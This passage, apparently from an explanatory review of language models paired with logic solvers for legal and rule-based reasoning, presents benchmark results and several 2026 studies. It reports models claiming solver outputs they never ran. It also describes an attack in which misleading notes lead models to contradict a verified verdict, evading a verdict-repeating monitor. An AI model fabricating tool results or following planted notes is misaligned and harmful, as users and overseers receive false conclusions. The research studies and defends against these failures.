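
| Model | Direct answer | Model reports a result | Solver runs |
|---|---|---|---|
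| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

The prompt for the middle column told the model to run the solver, but the models reported results without running it. In 15.3% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B reported an entailment or contradiction where the real solver found neither. For Qwen, the figure was 52.5%, or 28.6% excluding invalid programs.

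A solver can only be as accurate as its formulas, whereas a model that ignores its own faulty formulas can fall back on the text and still get the right answer. This probably explains why the middle column beats the last one. It also means that the answer comes from an informal judgement and not from the formulas beside it, even though they look like a proof.

When DeepSeek answered directly, it mistook a neutral claim for an entailed one in 12.1% of cases and an entailed claim for a neutral one in 9.8%. With the solver, the first error fell to 1.1% and the second rose to 21.5%. This could be a good trade-off for a lawyer who mainly wants to avoid relying on a right that the contract doesn't grant.

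The loss in accuracy is less certain than the table suggests. Some of it comes from invalid programs, which made up 23.6% of the programs DeepSeek wrote. Claude wrote no invalid programs. The published breakdown of its solver errors adds up to about 12%, but the table implies 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, the solver was more accurate than the informal method for Claude, the strongest model in the study.

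### Tax, baggage and housing rules

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about applying rules on American federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model receives the rules and the facts of a case. It can answer directly, or it can write a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, for a separate system to run.

The table shows results on the hardest tasks, using the model with the best single score for each type. "Examples" means the prompt included sample programs. The top two rows give the percentage correct, and the others give a score out of 100 that weights "yes" and "no" answers equally.

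| Task | Model | Direct | Program, no examples | Program, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Baggage fee | o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Claims about tax | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Housing law | GPT-5.1 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Having the model write a program helped with housing law but hurt with claims about tax. For baggage fees, it helped only when the prompt included examples. The hard sets are small, so the true accuracy behind the 44.4% score for tax could be anywhere from 29% to 60%. More capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, though newer models may still make the same kinds of error.

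Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was encoding the wrong facts, such as a taxpayer's filing status. If a program lists a married taxpayer as single, Prolog will derive the wrong tax even though every logical step is valid, but the taxpayer could read the incorrect line and correct it. With baggage fees, most errors were numerical, such as failing to find the cheapest way to count the bags.

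### The narration gap

When a solver reaches a conclusion in logic, a language model usually has to put it back into words. The proof covers only the middle of the process:

| Step | What does it | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Formalise the question | Language model | Nothing |
| Decide what follows | Solver | The verdict is correct for these formulas |
| Tell the user | Language model | Nothing |

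Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied the last step. They gave five small open models a verdict that they had already checked and asked for the conclusion in plain language. One example asks whether this formula can be true:

(*x* ∨ *y*) ∧ ¬*x* ∧ ¬*y*.

It can't, because the last two parts require both *x* and *y* to be false, while the first requires at least one of them to be true. The real test formulas had 8 or 10 variables, few enough to check every combination.

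Without interference, the models almost always reported the verdict correctly. The researchers then added misleading text, either inside the formula or in a note beside it. A note might claim that the verdict came from an outdated version of the problem. With this text, the models gave the opposite of the verified conclusion in 61% of trials. One of the most effective notes contained no command and succeeded 71% of the time.

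In more than half of these failures, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then concluded the opposite. For example, it might write that the solver had found the formula unsatisfiable but that the formula could be true. A monitor that checked only whether the model had repeated the verdict correctly would miss these failures.

Warning the model not to trust the formula or the notes cut the failure rate to 14%. When the attacker knew about the warning and wrote a note to counter it, the rate rose to as much as 43%. Huang and Deng recommend leaving the model out of this step. If the solver's verdict is "unsatisfiable", ordinary software can print the corresponding answer every time.

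The fixed sentence works for a yes or no, but someone who asks why the contract forbids keeping a copy needs lines 1 to 5 of the proof as well as the verdict. If a model retells those lines, the fixed sentence doesn't guarantee that the retelling is accurate. XPLAIN avoided this problem by using hand-written routines to turn its records into English, which produced stiffer prose but couldn't be thrown off by a misleading note. The experiment tested deliberate attacks on small models, so the 61% is not an estimate of how often solver results get distorted in normal use.

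### Whether a learned checker would be enough

In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue that certified correctness requires a symbolic checker, a program that tests each answer against explicit rules. They limit the claim to problems where people can state the rules, checking takes little computation and violations have serious consequences. Sudoku is their main example. One neural network solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of harder puzzles, which mostly had fewer digits filled in. A better network solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles. A checker can detect the wrong answers to the other 10.5% almost instantly and pass those puzzles to an ordinary solver.

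Their central point holds even if those networks are strong. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, a user can't tell from its accuracy whether a particular answer is one of the exceptions. A sound checker can determine that for each answer. They also want the checker placed between the model and the user, so that the model can't skip it or override its result.

One objection is that a good enough language model could do the checking. It could judge a proof directly, or compare a contract with its translation, which no Sudoku checker can do. Kong and colleagues reply that a learned judge will sometimes accept a wrong answer, so the guarantee is again only probabilistic. If the model only translates and a sound program checks the result, they count that as support for their position.

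The reply succeeds for the step from formulas to conclusion. It is less convincing for the whole process from contract to advice, because the program checks only the formulas. Their test for refuting their view is also odd. They would give up the view if a purely neural system broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a new kind of puzzle. But a system with a 0.5% error rate still wouldn't certify any particular answer, so by their own argument it shouldn't refute them.

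Only people and other learned systems can check the translation. One method that Wang and colleagues cite translates the formulas back into ordinary language and then into logic again, to see whether the meaning has changed. If a model assumes in both directions that returning documents leaves no copies behind, the comparison will not reveal the assumption. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver should instead find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a neutral verdict and present them to a lawyer. In the example, the lawyer would have to decide whether "all materials" includes photocopies.
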